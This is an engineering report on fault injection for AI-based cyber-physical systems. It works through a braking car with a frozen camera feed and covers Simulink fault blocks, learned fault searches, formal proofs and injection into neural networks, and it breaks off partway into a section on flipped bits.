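# Fault injection for cyber-physical AI systems: models, simulations and deployed systems compared

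## What fault injection is and where faults can be injected

Fault injection is a testing technique in which engineers deliberately cause a fault and observe how a system responds. The fault might be a flipped bit in a processor register, a message that never arrives or mud on a camera lens. Waiting for faults to occur naturally is slow, because a safety system may run for years between them. Natural faults are also hard to diagnose, because the resulting crash can destroy the evidence and may come long after the original fault. With an injected fault, engineers know when and where it occurs and already have recording instruments running.

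A cyber-physical AI system is a machine whose computers sense and act on the physical world in a closed loop that includes at least one learned component. A learned component gets its behaviour from training data and is usually a neural network that recognises objects, plans a path or steers. Self-driving cars, drones and many robot arms are systems of this kind.

Fault injection dates from the 1970s, when engineers shorted connections on circuit boards and recorded how the computer responded. Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer (1997), in *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools*, describe the more elaborate tools that followed. Messaline, a French tool, forced faults onto the pins of chips at up to 32 points at once, and its users tried it on a computerised railway interlocking. FIST, from Chalmers University in Sweden, exposed one of two processors to heavy-ion radiation in a vacuum chamber and used the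 other as a reference. Later, software tools such as Ferrari overwrote registers and memory in a running computer, without special hardware. On MARS, a fault-tolerant computer from Vienna, radiation, electromagnetic interference and pin-level injection produced different types of errors, and Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of Physical and Software-Implemented Fault Injection Techniques*, compared a software technique with three physical ones on the same machine. Tools for self-driving cars came later. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) lists three, AVFI, Kayotee and DriveFI, and credits Kayotee's closed-loop simulation with showing how errors spread and where they stop.

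### A frozen camera image, from fault to failure

In a car that brakes automatically for obstacles, a front camera sends frames to a neural network, which estimates where the obstacles are, and a controller turns the estimate into a brake command. A bug in the camera software could make the camera send the same frame repeatedly.

Bugs of this kind occur in cars on the road. In October 2025 Toyota told the US road-safety regulator that parking software in some of its vehicles can briefly freeze the rear-view image (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V744*, 2025). The recall covers 1.02 million vehicles (Carrier Management, 2025). The image can freeze for up to 1.8 seconds if the driver shifts into reverse 0.7 to 2.6 seconds after starting the car, according to the trade newsletter Dealership Guy (*Toyota is recalling over 1 million vehicles due to faulty rear cameras*, 2025). Here the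 stale image goes to a person rather than to a network, as it does in the braking car.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A *fault* is the cause of an error, here the bug. It lies dormant until some condition triggers it. An *error* is the wrong internal state that an active fault produces, here an out-of-date obstacle position. A *failure* is wrong behaviour visible from outside the system, here the car braking late or not at all. Which term applies depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If the system is the camera alone, the stale frame is already a failure, and that failure is a fault for the network downstream.

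The outcome depends heavily on how long the fault lasts. Suppose the car approaches a stationary obstacle at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and brakes at 8 m/s², so it needs 13.9² / (2 × 8), or about 12 metres, to stop. It normally starts braking 20 metres from the obstacle, and the image freezes when it is 30 metres away.

- After a freeze of 0.3 seconds the car has moved 4 metres. Fresh frames return with 26 metres to go, before braking was due, and nobody outside notices anything.
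- After 1 second 16 metres remain. The car brakes late and stops 4 metres short of the obstacle.
- After 1.8 seconds 5 metres remain, and the car hits the obstacle at nearly 40 km/h.

In the 0.3-second case, the error disappeared before it affected the car's behaviour, which is called *masking*. Avižienis and his co-authors use the term only for compensation that designers build in deliberately. Here it covers any cause, because a tester who sees no effect often cannot tell at first why. They give two general reasons why an error may never become a failure. The system may contain redundancy, planned or accidental, or it may not use the incorrect part of its state or may overwrite it with a fresh value in time.

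Cars often get redundancy from a second kind of sensor. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) examined a driving system that combines camera images with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. The system tolerated small shifts in camera alignment and gradual changes in brightness because the lidar compensated for them. It did not tolerate broken lenses, blur, occlusion or overexposure. A frozen frame is hard for such a system to detect because the picture is sharp and plausible, and only its timestamp or its disagreement with the lidar reveals the fault.

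In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) observed masking on a large scale when they used DriveFI to test driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu. None of the 5,000 random injections they made over several weeks produced a safety hazard. They offer three explanations. The software recomputes its state 60 to 100 times a second, so a momentary fault has little time to reach the actuators. Filters and the controller smooth out stray values. Many driving scenes are also harmless even with a fault, because nothing is near the car. Frequent recomputation doesn't protect against a freeze, though, because every cycle starts from the same stale frame until the freeze ends.

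The effect of losing camera frames depends on the driving scenario. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) ran driving software on an embedded computer against simulated traffic and discarded a share of the camera frames. With 1% of frames discarded, a system with separate perception, planning and control completed at least 97% of its runs in every scenario. With 10% discarded, it completed 94% when following another vehicle and 89% on sharp bends, but only 55% when overtaking.

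### The closed loop and the faults in each part

Jha and his co-authors label the signals in the loop with symbols, which help specify where a fault is injected. At time *t* the sensors deliver *I*ₜ (images, laser scans, satellite position) and the car's instruments deliver *M*ₜ (speed, acceleration). The learned component turns these into raw commands *U*ₜ. A controller smooths the commands into *A*ₜ, the throttle, brake and steering values that go to the actuators. The actuators move the *plant*, the physical system being controlled, which here is the car. The car's new position then determines what the sensors record at *t* + 1.

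That last step closes the loop, so the effect of a fault is hard to determine by looking at any one part. If a wrong steering command moves the car to the left, the next image shows the lane from further left, and the software may correct the mistake or make it worse. The stages can also run at different rates. In Yuan and Kurdahi's setup, the cameras run at 10 frames a second and the controller issues 100 commands a second, so about ten commands are based on one bad frame. Some designs have fewer stages. PilotNet, which they also tested, is a single network that maps the front image directly to a steering command, so it has no intermediate list of obstacles to corrupt or check.

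| Part | Job in the braking car | Faults to inject |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Record the road and the car's speed | Frozen, blank, blurred or incomplete image; constant offset; late data |
| Learned component | Estimates where obstacles are | Flipped bits in its weights or intermediate values; an outdated version on board |
| Controller and other software | Turns the estimate into commands | Bugs; corrupted variables; wrong settings |
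| Onboard computer | Runs the software | Flipped bits in registers; overload that delays results; a crash |
| Communication links | Carry data between the parts | Lost, late or corrupted messages |
| Actuators | Apply brake, throttle and steering | A jammed, slow or weak actuator |
| Plant | Moves and stops | Worn brakes; a flat tyre |

In any of these parts, data can have the wrong content, arrive at the wrong time, or not arrive at all. Missing data is usually the easiest to detect. For example, Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct Loss of Back Up Camera Feed*, on its 2026 recall, describes a rear-view image that stays blank for up to 11 seconds, which any driver will notice. Wrong content within the normal range is harder to detect. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the list of sensor failure modes from the car-safety standard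 ISO 26262: out-of-range signals, offsets, oscillation, and signals stuck at a valid value, which include the frozen image.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts camera faults by origin: hardware (a cracked lens), environment (deposits on the protective window), calibration (leftover lens distortion), software (the lower half of the frame missing) and combinations, such as a broken lens with condensation. Knowing the origin helps in deciding how likely a fault is and how long it lasts. A cracked lens, for example, stays cracked until it is repaired or replaced.

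*A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) also lists deployment mistakes, which occur further from the sensors and include outdated networks and wrong file paths. Software faults can affect braking. Consumer Reports describes a Hyundai recall in which front-camera software may apply the brakes too early and without warning. By late April 2026, Hyundai had 376 reports, including four crashes in which another vehicle hit the braking car from behind. A test that checks only whether the car stops in time would miss this fault.

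A car can also go wrong when every part is working, because its network may misjudge a scene unlike anything in its training data, such as an overturned lorry with its roof towards the camera. Writers do not always distinguish this from a fault. The survey *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020) lists a wrong reaction to a scenario "never encountered before" alongside a failed camera. Skoglund and his co-authors explain that the standards treat the two separately, with ISO 26262 covering malfunctions and ISO 21448 covering functions that fall short under certain conditions although nothing has broken. In this report, fault injection means changing the machine or the signals inside it, but not its surroundings. Mud on the lens therefore counts as an injected fault, while fog on the road does not, even if both blur the image equally.

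The rule is not sharp, since poor training could be called a fault in the design. The outcome also does not always reveal whether a fault or the design was the cause. Jha and his co-authors discuss a fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot in which the car ahead changed lanes and the software recognised the next vehicle too late. Investigators attributed the crash to the design, but a passing fault that delayed recognition could have had the same result. The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ, and better training data would not fix a frozen camera, for example.

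### The parts of a campaign

A *campaign* is a planned set of injection runs. It starts from a *fault model*, a description of the fault to inject: its type, place, start, duration and size. An example for the braking car might be "repeat the last front-camera frame, starting 30 metres from the obstacle, for 1 second". The *fault space* is the set of all faults that a fault model allows, and it grows quickly. Three cameras, 50 start times and 10 durations give 1,500 faults, and running each in 20 traffic situations takes 30,000 runs. Jha and his co-authors listed 98,400 faults and calculated that simulating them all would take 615 days, or about nine minutes per fault.

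Each fault needs an *operating scenario*, which covers the road, the traffic, the weather and what the car is trying to do. In one example, the injector raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6 on a motorway. The car crashes because another driver has just begun to cut in, reducing the car's safety margin from 20 metres to 2. With the full 20 metres, the same fault might well have had no noticeable effect.

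Then come the measurements and the *oracle*, the rule that decides whether a run was safe. Jha and his co-authors use a margin,

δ = *d*_safe − *d*_stop,

where *d*_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and *d*_stop is the distance it needs to stop at its maximum comfortable deceleration. The car is safe while δ is above zero, both along its direction of travel and sideways. A fault is critical if δ is positive without it and zero or negative with it. If the hard-braking figure of 12 metres stands in for *d*_stop, the margins at the end of the three freezes above are about 14, 4 and −7 metres. The 1-second freeze passes, although a stricter oracle that also required braking to begin on time would reject it.

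The oracle in DriveFI takes its distances from the car's own sensors. This is reasonable when the fault is in the throttle command, but a frozen camera would keep reporting 30 metres while the real gap closed. For sensor faults, the distance has to come from a source the fault can't affect, either the simulator's record of positions or a separate instrument on a test track.

A fault injection campaign also needs a fault-free reference, the *golden run*. In the workflow in *Simulation-Based Fault and Attack Injection at System-level*, from the European research project VALU3S, engineers choose a scenario, run it without faults, log everything, configure the injections, carry them out one by one, and compare the results with the golden run. Without this reference, a collision after an injection is weak evidence that the fault caused it, since the car might have hit the obstacle anyway. If timing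 varies between runs, one golden run is probably too few, because engineers have to separate the fault's effect from normal variation.

The comparison also reveals injections that had no effect. Skoglund and his co-authors forced single bits of the sensor readings to 1 before a neural network used the readings to estimate a battery's charge. Eight of the bits were already 1 in every reading, so forcing them changed nothing, and those runs are not evidence of robustness. Good records help identify such runs and also make surprising runs repeatable. The toolkit in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* stores the fault, its severity and the random seeds for every frame, which is enough to regenerate each corrupted image from the clean one.

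### Three approaches and their names

The same frozen image can go into three quite different settings. What separates them is how much of the machine is real.

In *model-based injection*, the engineer works without the physical machine and injects faults into either a *system model* (equations or block diagrams that represent the machine and its controller) or the neural network run by itself, without a plant. To inject a freeze into the equations, the engineer holds the measured distance constant for a while. When testing the network, the engineer feeds it the same picture repeatedly and compares its output with the correct answer.

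In *simulation-based injection*, the real software runs in a simulated world. The driving software runs in closed loop with a simulated road, and the injector repeats frames on their way from the simulated camera. The simulation may be a *digital twin*, which represents one particular machine and is kept matched to it through data. A *hardware-in-the-loop* setup also includes the real onboard computer.

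*Operational injection* uses the complete physical system, on a test site or in service. For example, a real car drives towards a real obstacle, preferably a soft one, while a device or added software holds back the new frames.

Other authors define these categories differently. Hsueh and his co-authors classified injection by project stage, using "simulation-based" for designs that existed only as high-level abstractions and "prototype-based" for anything already built. Skoglund and his co-authors count injection into hardware, software and system models as simulation-based. *Fault Injection in Mixed-Signal Environment*, a paper on chip design, calls injection into a simulation model "software-based", whereas "software-implemented" injection elsewhere usually means adding code that corrupts a real program or its data. Skoglund and his co-authors classify their battery experiment as software-implemented,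 but under the definitions above it is model-based, because the network processed recorded data and no battery was present. A result labelled "simulation-based" may therefore come from a few equations or from a complete driving program.

"Model" is the most confusing term. To a control engineer, it means the equations that describe the car. In Yu et al. and in ISO/PAS 8800, the newer standard on AI in road vehicles, an "AI model" is the trained network. A bit flip "in the model" could therefore mean changing a term in an equation or one of the network's millions of weights. Here, "system model" always means the equations or block diagrams, and the trained network is always called "the network" or "the learned component".

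## Injecting faults into a mathematical model of the system

A system model usually exists well before the machine does. Engineers who design cars, aircraft and industrial controllers often draw it in Simulink, a modelling program from MathWorks. A Simulink model is a diagram in which each block computes an output from its inputs, such as speed from acceleration, and the lines between blocks carry the signals. Simulink runs the model in small time steps. For the braking car, the diagram links a distance estimate, a controller and equations for the plant in a closed loop.

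A fault-injection run on such a diagram often takes seconds and cannot damage any hardware, and the work can start before anyone has written the onboard software. However, how far the results apply to the car depends on what the engineers included in the diagram.

### How a fault enters a block diagram

Moradi, Van Acker and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Implemented Hybrid Fault Injection for Simulink*, automated most of the procedure and tried it on a model of a car's electric window. The steps below apply the procedure to the braking car.

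1. The engineer chooses a signal, here the distance estimate on its way to the controller.
2. A fault block goes into that line. It contains a switch with two inputs, one for the correct signal and one for an altered version.
3. The engineer sets when the switch flips to the altered version (the trigger) and how long it stays there.
4. The program runs the model without the fault, which gives the golden run, and then with it, once for each setting.
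5. The engineer compares the recorded signals, or a monitoring block checks a safety rule during the run.

In the fault-free window model, the window rises until a current sensor detects an obstruction, then stops and moves back down. With the fault active, the window does not move.

The fault block itself is simple. If *y*(*t*) is the correct signal and *f*(*t*) the altered one, the controller receives

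*ỹ*(*t*) = [1 − *s*(*t*)] · *y*(*t*) + *s*(*t*) · *f*(*t*),

where the switch *s*(*t*) is 1 from the start of the fault, *t*₀, until *t*₀ + *D*, and 0 at all other times. The types of fault differ only in *f*.

| Fault | Altered signal *f*(*t*) | Effect on the distance estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | *y*(*t*) + *b* | Every reading is, say, 5 m too long |
| Noise | *y*(*t*) + *n*(*t*), with *n* a new random number at each step | Readings jump around the true distance |
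| Stuck value | a constant *c*; for a freeze, the last value before *t*₀ | The reading stays at 50 m while the car approaches |
| Delay | *y*(*t* − *τ*) | The controller gets the distance from *τ* seconds ago |
| Dropout | *y*(*t*) with probability 1 − *p*, otherwise the last value received | Some readings never arrive |

Some of these faults have similar effects. At 20 m/s, a delay of 0.3 seconds makes the obstacle appear 6 metres further away than it is, so it acts like a bias that shrinks as the car slows down. The effect of dropout depends on what the receiving software does when no message arrives. If it keeps the last value, as in the table, dropout acts like a series of short freezes. If it substitutes zero, the controller needlessly brakes hard, as if the obstacle were at the bumper. One lost message can cause either late or needless braking, so the engineer has to know which rule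 the real software follows.

Ready-made blocks save much of this work. *DELFASE* (Sedaghatbaf, Moradi and colleagues, 2022) uses one called FIBlock, which offers the five faults in the table and bit flips. The user sets the fault's type, size, trigger event and duration. MathWorks sells a tool called Simulink Fault Analyzer, which stores the fault descriptions in a separate file from the model, so the golden run and the faulty runs use the same diagram. It can start a fault at the beginning of a run, at a set time, by hand or when a condition is met, such as "speed above 200 km/h" in MathWorks' *Simulink Fault Analyzer Essentials, Part 1*. For the braking car, "obstacle closer than 50 metres" would be a better trigger than a set time, because the fault would start at the same distance from the obstacle whatever the car's speed.

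### The braking car, calculated three times

Suppose the car travels at *v* = 20 m/s (72 km/h) and an obstacle comes into view at *d* = 50 metres. Perception freezes at that moment, so the controller keeps receiving "road clear" for *T* seconds. Then fresh data arrive and the car brakes at *a* = 6 m/s² until it stops.

Braking takes *v*²/(2*a*) = 400/12 = 33.3 metres. That leaves 16.7 metres, which the car covers in 0.83 seconds. The car avoids a collision unless the freeze lasts longer than that.

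This first model assumes that the brakes respond at once. If they need a time *τ* to take hold, the car travels at full speed for *T* + *τ* seconds, and the safety margin becomes

δ = *d* − *v*(*T* + *τ*) − *v*²/(2*a*).

Setting δ to zero gives the longest freeze the car can tolerate:

*T*_max = *d*/*v* − *v*/(2*a*) − *τ*.

With a brake lag of 0.2 seconds, *T*_max falls to 0.63 seconds. On a wet road where the car can decelerate at only 4.5 m/s², the braking distance is 44.4 metres and *T*_max falls to about 0.08 seconds.

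| What the model includes | Longest tolerable freeze | 0.5 s freeze | 0.7 s freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant brakes, dry road | 0.83 s | Stops 6.7 m short | Stops 2.7 m short |
| 0.2 s brake lag, dry road | 0.63 s | Stops 2.7 m short | Hits at 14 km/h |
| 0.2 s brake lag, wet road | 0.08 s | Hits at 31 km/h | Hits at 38 km/h |

The fault is the same and the arithmetic is correct in every row, but whether a half-second freeze counts as dangerous depends on whether the model includes a wet road. With a camera that delivers ten frames a second, as in Yuan and Kurdahi's tests, a single repeated frame lasts 0.1 seconds, which is already too long on a wet road. Speed matters nearly as much. At 22 m/s, the longest tolerable freeze in any of the models is 0.44 seconds, about half the original figure.

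A formula suffices here because the deceleration is constant. Real emergency braking often comes in stages, with partial braking before full braking, and the engineer then has to find the limit by running the model. If longer freezes are always worse, seven runs are enough to locate a limit between 0 and 1 second to within 0.01 seconds, because each run halves the remaining interval. The time step also has to be small enough, since a model that advances in steps of 0.1 seconds cannot represent a limit of 0.08 seconds.

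### Searching for the dangerous faults

Halving the interval works for one parameter, but a fault with a size, a start and a duration has three, and a fault that alters a signal differently at every time step has hundreds. Drawing faults at random is the simplest way to explore such a fault space, but most of them may be harmless, as the 5,000 random injections by Jha and his co-authors were.

Moradi, Van Acker and Denil (2023), in *Failure Identification Using Model-Implemented Fault Injection with Domain Knowledge-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to look for dangerous faults instead. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each and gradually comes to prefer those that pay. Here the agent watches signals such as speed and distance at every time step and sets the value and activation of the fault. In the simplest version,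 its reward is

reward = safe distance − actual distance,

which is the safety margin with its sign reversed. The closer the car comes to a collision, the more the agent earns, and a positive reward means that the car has broken the safety rule. A graded reward matters because a plain "safe" or "unsafe" would not tell the agent that a harmless fault had almost been a harmful one. In another version, they wrote the rule in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about signals over time, such as "the distance stays above the limit for the first 30 seconds". Software can calculate from such a statement how narrowly a run satisfied or broke it.

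The tests used two Simulink models from MathWorks and gave random injection about as much computing time as the agents. For adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a safe gap to the car in front, the agents altered the speed signal and found ten faults that broke the safety rule. Random injection found none in a campaign of about 70,000 runs and one in a campaign of about 450,000. For automatic emergency braking, the agents added noise to a signal. They found one such fault with default settings and six after lengthy tuning of the learning algorithms, while random injection found none in the shorter campaign and three in the longer one. The worst of those three was slightly more severe than any fault the agents found.

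The random baseline was weak, however. It drew a new fault value at every time step, which is ten times a second in the cruise-control model. Values that change so fast probably cancel out before the car's speed can respond, whereas the agents could learn to hold a harmful value. A random search over constant faults, each with one size and duration, would have been a stronger baseline.

DELFASE tests a cruise-control model in Simulink. Each fault adds a constant offset to the acceleration signal and has a size, a start time and a duration between 0 and 7. A fault is critical if the gap to the car in front drops below 4 metres. About one in ten randomly sampled faults was critical.

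To do better, Sedaghatbaf and colleagues used a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator generates 128 faults per round, and the Simulink model simulates each one. The discriminator learns from the outcomes to predict which faults are critical, and the generator then learns to generate faults that the discriminator classifies as critical. In "passive" mode, the program picks training faults at random. In "active" mode, it prioritizes faults that differ from those already used and for which the discriminator's predictions are uncertain.

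| Method | Faults injected | Critical faults | "Fault coverage" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 12,800 | 1,305 | 10% |
| DELFASE, passive mode | 12,800 | 10,328 | 81% |
| DELFASE, active mode | 12,800 | 11,425 | 89% |

"Fault coverage" in the last column is the share of injected faults that proved critical, usually called a hit rate. It is not the share of all dangerous faults that the method found, so 89% does not mean that only 11% of dangerous faults remain undiscovered. A generator that had learned one dangerous combination and kept producing near copies would score close to 100%. The active mode selects for unfamiliar faults, which works against such repetition, but the paper gives no measure of how widely the 11,425 critical faults are spread.

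The random result is more useful for estimating risk because its samples are spread evenly over the fault space. It shows that about a tenth of that space is critical, which neither DELFASE figure can show. This fraction depends on the chosen limits. The team stopped at 7 because larger values nearly always broke the rule. Of 100 faults with at least two values above 7, 87 were critical, so wider limits would have raised the fraction without any change to the car.

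How much the learned search helps also depends on the number of injections. After 1,280 injections, the passive mode had found no critical faults, while random sampling had found 135 and the active mode 386. The methods differ little in running time. All 12,800 injections took 7.6 hours in active mode and 8.6 hours with random sampling. A harmless run took about 2.4 seconds, but the model stops as soon as the gap becomes too small, so runs with critical faults are shorter.

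Both methods use neural networks to choose the faults, but neither paper describes a learned component inside the car. It is still an open question whether the search methods they demonstrate would find the weak points of a car that uses a neural network for perception. Finding no fault also does not prove much because, as Moradi, Van Acker and Denil acknowledge, the agent may have had the wrong settings.

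### What newer Simulink work adds

*Fault Injection for Simulink-based CPS Models* (Yadav, Mandrioli et al., 2025) compares ten injection tools and finds that none selects the injection time automatically. The user picks times at random or tries them all. The two search methods above automate this choice by controlling a fault block that has no search of its own. None of the tools selects faults according to which parts of the model they exercise, although industrial models can have hundreds of blocks. Most of the tools also place faults without regard to what a signal means. In an earlier experiment on an automatic gearbox, the injector replaced signals with their absolute value, which had no effect on the signals that were never negative. None of the ten tools can inject faults into lookup tables, which store measured quantities such as friction coefficients.

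In *mutation testing*, engineers put small design mistakes into a model to find out whether their tests detect them. Kavak, Kilincceker and colleagues (2026) did this with three production models from DUCO, a Belgian maker of ventilation systems, in *Mutation Testing of Simulink Cyber-Physical System Models*. The company's tests missed 209 of the 459 faulty variants. For one model, the tests exercised every decision and every condition in the diagram and still missed 16 of 89 variants.

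Some of the 209 are not real faults. For example, switching a multiplication block from element-by-element to matrix mode makes no difference if it multiplies by a single number. Engineers have to remove most such cases by hand. Even so, the result shows that it is risky for injection campaigns to rely on existing tests as their oracle. If a run raises no alarm, the system may have masked the fault, or nobody may have written a check for its effect.

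Language models can now write the faulty variants. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Simulink-Stateflow Mutant Generation* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) used eight language models released in 2023 and 2024 to generate 38,400 variants of four controllers, including one for a fridge and one for a pacemaker. The fastest model generated variants up to 13 times as quickly as a conventional program with hand-written rules, and the language models produced fewer duplicates and fewer variants that behave just like the original. The time saved may be modest in practice, since running the variants also takes time. One pacemaker test covers 300 seconds of signals, and at DUCO, 324 variants of one model took 3.6 hours.

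Most of these tools change signals and logic, and fewer change the plant. Tosoni (2026), in *Faulty Behaviors Simulation in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems for Safety Analysis*, notes that simulators often allow faults only at the interfaces of a subsystem, which hides what happens inside it. His thesis adapts the standard list of electrical faults to mechanical and thermal parts by analogy. If force corresponds to voltage and velocity to current, an open circuit, which carries no current, corresponds to a part that cannot move. Tosoni applied the approach to electric motors, acceleration sensors and battery packs, among others. For the braking car, it could model a seized brake piston, whereas most tools can only inject a wrong brake signal.

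### Proving that no fault in the model is dangerous

Even a clever search can miss a dangerous fault that lies between the ones it tried. Formal methods can rule this out by mathematically proving properties of the model.

The braking car is simple enough to show how. On the dry road with a brake lag of 0.2 seconds, the margin is

δ = 50 − 20(*T* + 0.2) − 33.3 = 12.7 − 20*T*.

The margin shrinks as the freeze gets longer, so the longest freeze is the worst case. At *T* = 0.6 seconds, the margin is 0.7 metres. Every freeze of up to 0.6 seconds is therefore safe, including durations nobody tested. A lower speed, stronger brakes, a shorter lag or a more distant obstacle can only increase the margin, so the proof covers those cases too, whereas no number of test runs could cover every case.

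The guarantee has the form "if the car brakes at 6 m/s² or more, and the lag is at most 0.2 seconds, and so on, then it stops in time". On the wet road the first condition fails, so the proof, though correct, no longer applies, and a freeze of 0.1 seconds is enough for a collision. The proof also covers only the faults that someone wrote into the model, so a proof about frozen distance readings doesn't cover a reading that is 10 metres too long.

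In *Towards Formal Fault Injection for Safety Assessment of Automated Systems*, Farooqui and Sangchoolie (2023) propose combining formal proofs with fault injection. They note that formal methods usually work on abstract models, which may not fully represent the real system. Their trial case, in the traffic simulator SUMO, had one car following another on a 750-metre stretch of three-lane road. Both cars had to reach the end without colliding or exceeding 36 m/s.

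They tried two approaches. The first was to describe the cars to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, and have it search for a fault that makes the cars break a requirement. If the solver finds one, the engineer can replay it in SUMO. If it proves that none exists, the proof applies to the cars as described. The second approach was to have a program work out a simplified state diagram of the traffic by repeatedly probing the simulator, including with faults.

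Both ran into *state-space explosion*, in which the number of situations to consider grows beyond what a computer can handle. With distances up to 50 metres in steps of 0.1 metres and speeds up to 20 m/s in steps of 0.1 m/s, the braking car has about 100,000 combinations of distance and speed. A freeze adds the stale reading (500 possible values) and the time remaining (10 values, say), bringing the total to as many as 500 million. A second car multiplies the total again. In the two-car trial, attempts to learn a state diagram often never finished.

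Farooqui and Sangchoolie present their paper as a vision, and it contains no completed proof. Their suggestion to use the solver to narrow down the faults worth simulating is probably more realistic in the near term. A fault that the solver finds in a rough model is a good candidate for simulation in a detailed one, even if the rough model is incomplete.

### What a system model leaves out

Some omissions from a model, such as wet roads, can be fixed by adding the missing conditions. *Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (2016) describes a simulation in which the controller received a speed reading that was too low, and the car accelerated without being commanded to. The paper acknowledges that the simulation covered only straight-line driving on a dry road at medium speed, because cornering and some environmental conditions were hard to model accurately.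 Other omissions result from the nature of block diagrams.

An ordinary Simulink run does not account for computing time, so a block produces its output within the current time step however much work it involves. On the real computer, every calculation takes time, and a task that overruns its deadline delivers its result late. When Moradi and colleagues moved their window controller from the diagram to an embedded board, the fault blocks, which had taken no simulated time in the diagram, used processor time. This could have made the controller miss deadlines, adding a second, unintended fault. They therefore calculated how much time each task had to spare and split the injections over several versions of the program. An engineer can add a delay block to the model to represent a late result, but has to guess how long the delay is and when it occurs.

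The model and the deployed system can also use different number formats. Simulink normally calculates with 64-bit floating-point numbers, while an onboard computer might store the distance as a 16-bit whole number of centimetres. In that format, 50 metres is 5,000, and flipping bit 12 (where bit 0 is the least significant) turns it into 904, or about 9 metres. Flipping bit 12 of the 64-bit number changes the distance by less than the width of an atom, so a campaign that flipped bits in the diagram would record the fault as masked.

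The diagram also omits the software between the hardware and the controller. It shows a line carrying the distance directly from one block to the next, whereas in the car the reading passes through device drivers, the programs that operate the sensors and communication links, with their buffers, checksums and timeouts. If a driver delivers the same buffer twice, the engineer can imitate the effect in the model with a stuck value, but only if somebody already knows what the effect is. Moradi and colleagues list further faults that they could not reproduce at this level, including power surges, electrical contact between neighbouring wires, altered program memory and mistakes introduced during compilation. When engineers tried to reproduce ten of a drone's software faults in its system model, they succeeded with only four.

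For a cyber-physical AI system, the largest omission is usually the learned component. A block diagram of the braking car seldom contains a camera image, so a perception network would have no input. The engineer replaces the network with an *error model*, for example "the true distance plus some noise" or "the obstacle goes unnoticed in 10% of frames". Moradi, Van Acker and Denil suggest treating such components as black boxes and injecting faults into the signals that enter and leave them. This tests how the controller reacts to wrong perception, but not which wrong perceptions a given fault would cause. Mud on the lens, for example, changes pixels, and only the network determines whether the car then detects the obstacle late, in the wrong place or not at all.

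A simple error model can also give a badly wrong estimate of how often errors cluster. Suppose the network misses the obstacle in 10% of frames, at ten frames a second. On the dry road with brake lag, the car can go 0.63 seconds without detection and still avoid a collision, so seven missed frames in a row cause one. If misses are independent, the chance that the network misses all of the first seven frames is 0.1⁷, or one in ten million. But consecutive frames look almost alike, and a network that misses an oddly shaped lorry in one frame will probably miss it in the next. If the chance of another miss after a miss is 90%, the probability of seven in a row is 0.1 × 0.9⁶, or about 5%. Both versions have the same 10% error rate, and engineers have to run the network itself to find out which is closer to the truth, because the block diagram doesn't show how misses are correlated.

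## Injecting faults into the neural network

Engineers can run a network by itself on recorded data to find out how it responds to a faulty picture or a corrupted weight. For the braking car, they would have the network process video from earlier drives twice, once without the fault (the golden run) and once with it. If the fault is mud on part of the lens, the comparison shows how many frames in a row the network misses the obstacle, which the block diagram could not show. A graphics card can test tens of thousands of faults per hour on a small network. However, the recording does not change in response to the network's outputs, so the next frame is always the one the camera took during the original drive.

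### Four places to put the fault

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by *weights* set during training, adds up the products and passes the results, called *activations*, to the next layer. An engineer can inject faults into the network's inputs, weights, activations or final output.

Input faults represent problems in sensors and communication links. Injecting them requires little special software, because an ordinary numerical library can blank half an image or add an offset to a reading. For tabular data, Yu and colleagues list JENGA, a framework that introduces missing values, outliers and typing errors.

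Faults in weights and activations differ mainly in how long they last. A flipped bit in a stored weight affects every frame until the software reloads the network. A fault in an activation lasts only while the network processes one frame. Changing the network's output, for instance by deleting a detected obstacle, tests the components that receive the output rather than the network itself. The error models in a block diagram do the same.

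PyTorchFI is a widely used injector for networks written in PyTorch, a common programming library. PyTorch lets users attach a function called a *forward hook* to a layer and runs it each time the layer finishes its calculation. *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (2022) explains that PyTorchFI's hook goes through a list of positions and overwrites the value at each one according to the chosen error model. The network's own code doesn't change. TensorFI is a similar injector for TensorFlow, Google's library.

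Later tools mostly add logging and more control over the faults. PyTorchALFI, presented in *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (2023), can change the fault with every image or keep it for a whole batch, and it records each value before and after the injection. *MRFI* (2023) separates the function that picks the positions from the one that alters the values, so users can write their own version of either.

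All these tools work with layers and numbers and do not model the chip underneath. One fault in a chip's arithmetic circuits may corrupt a whole block of activations. *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* (2024) therefore used PyTorchFI to inject larger error patterns as well as single bit flips, specifying how much of a layer's output is corrupted and in which bits. Only tests on real chips, for example in a neutron beam, can show which patterns occur in practice.

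### What one flipped bit does

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit *s*, eight exponent bits that form a whole number *E*, and 23 mantissa bits *m*. Its value is

(−1)^*s* × 2^(*E* − 127) × 1.*m*.

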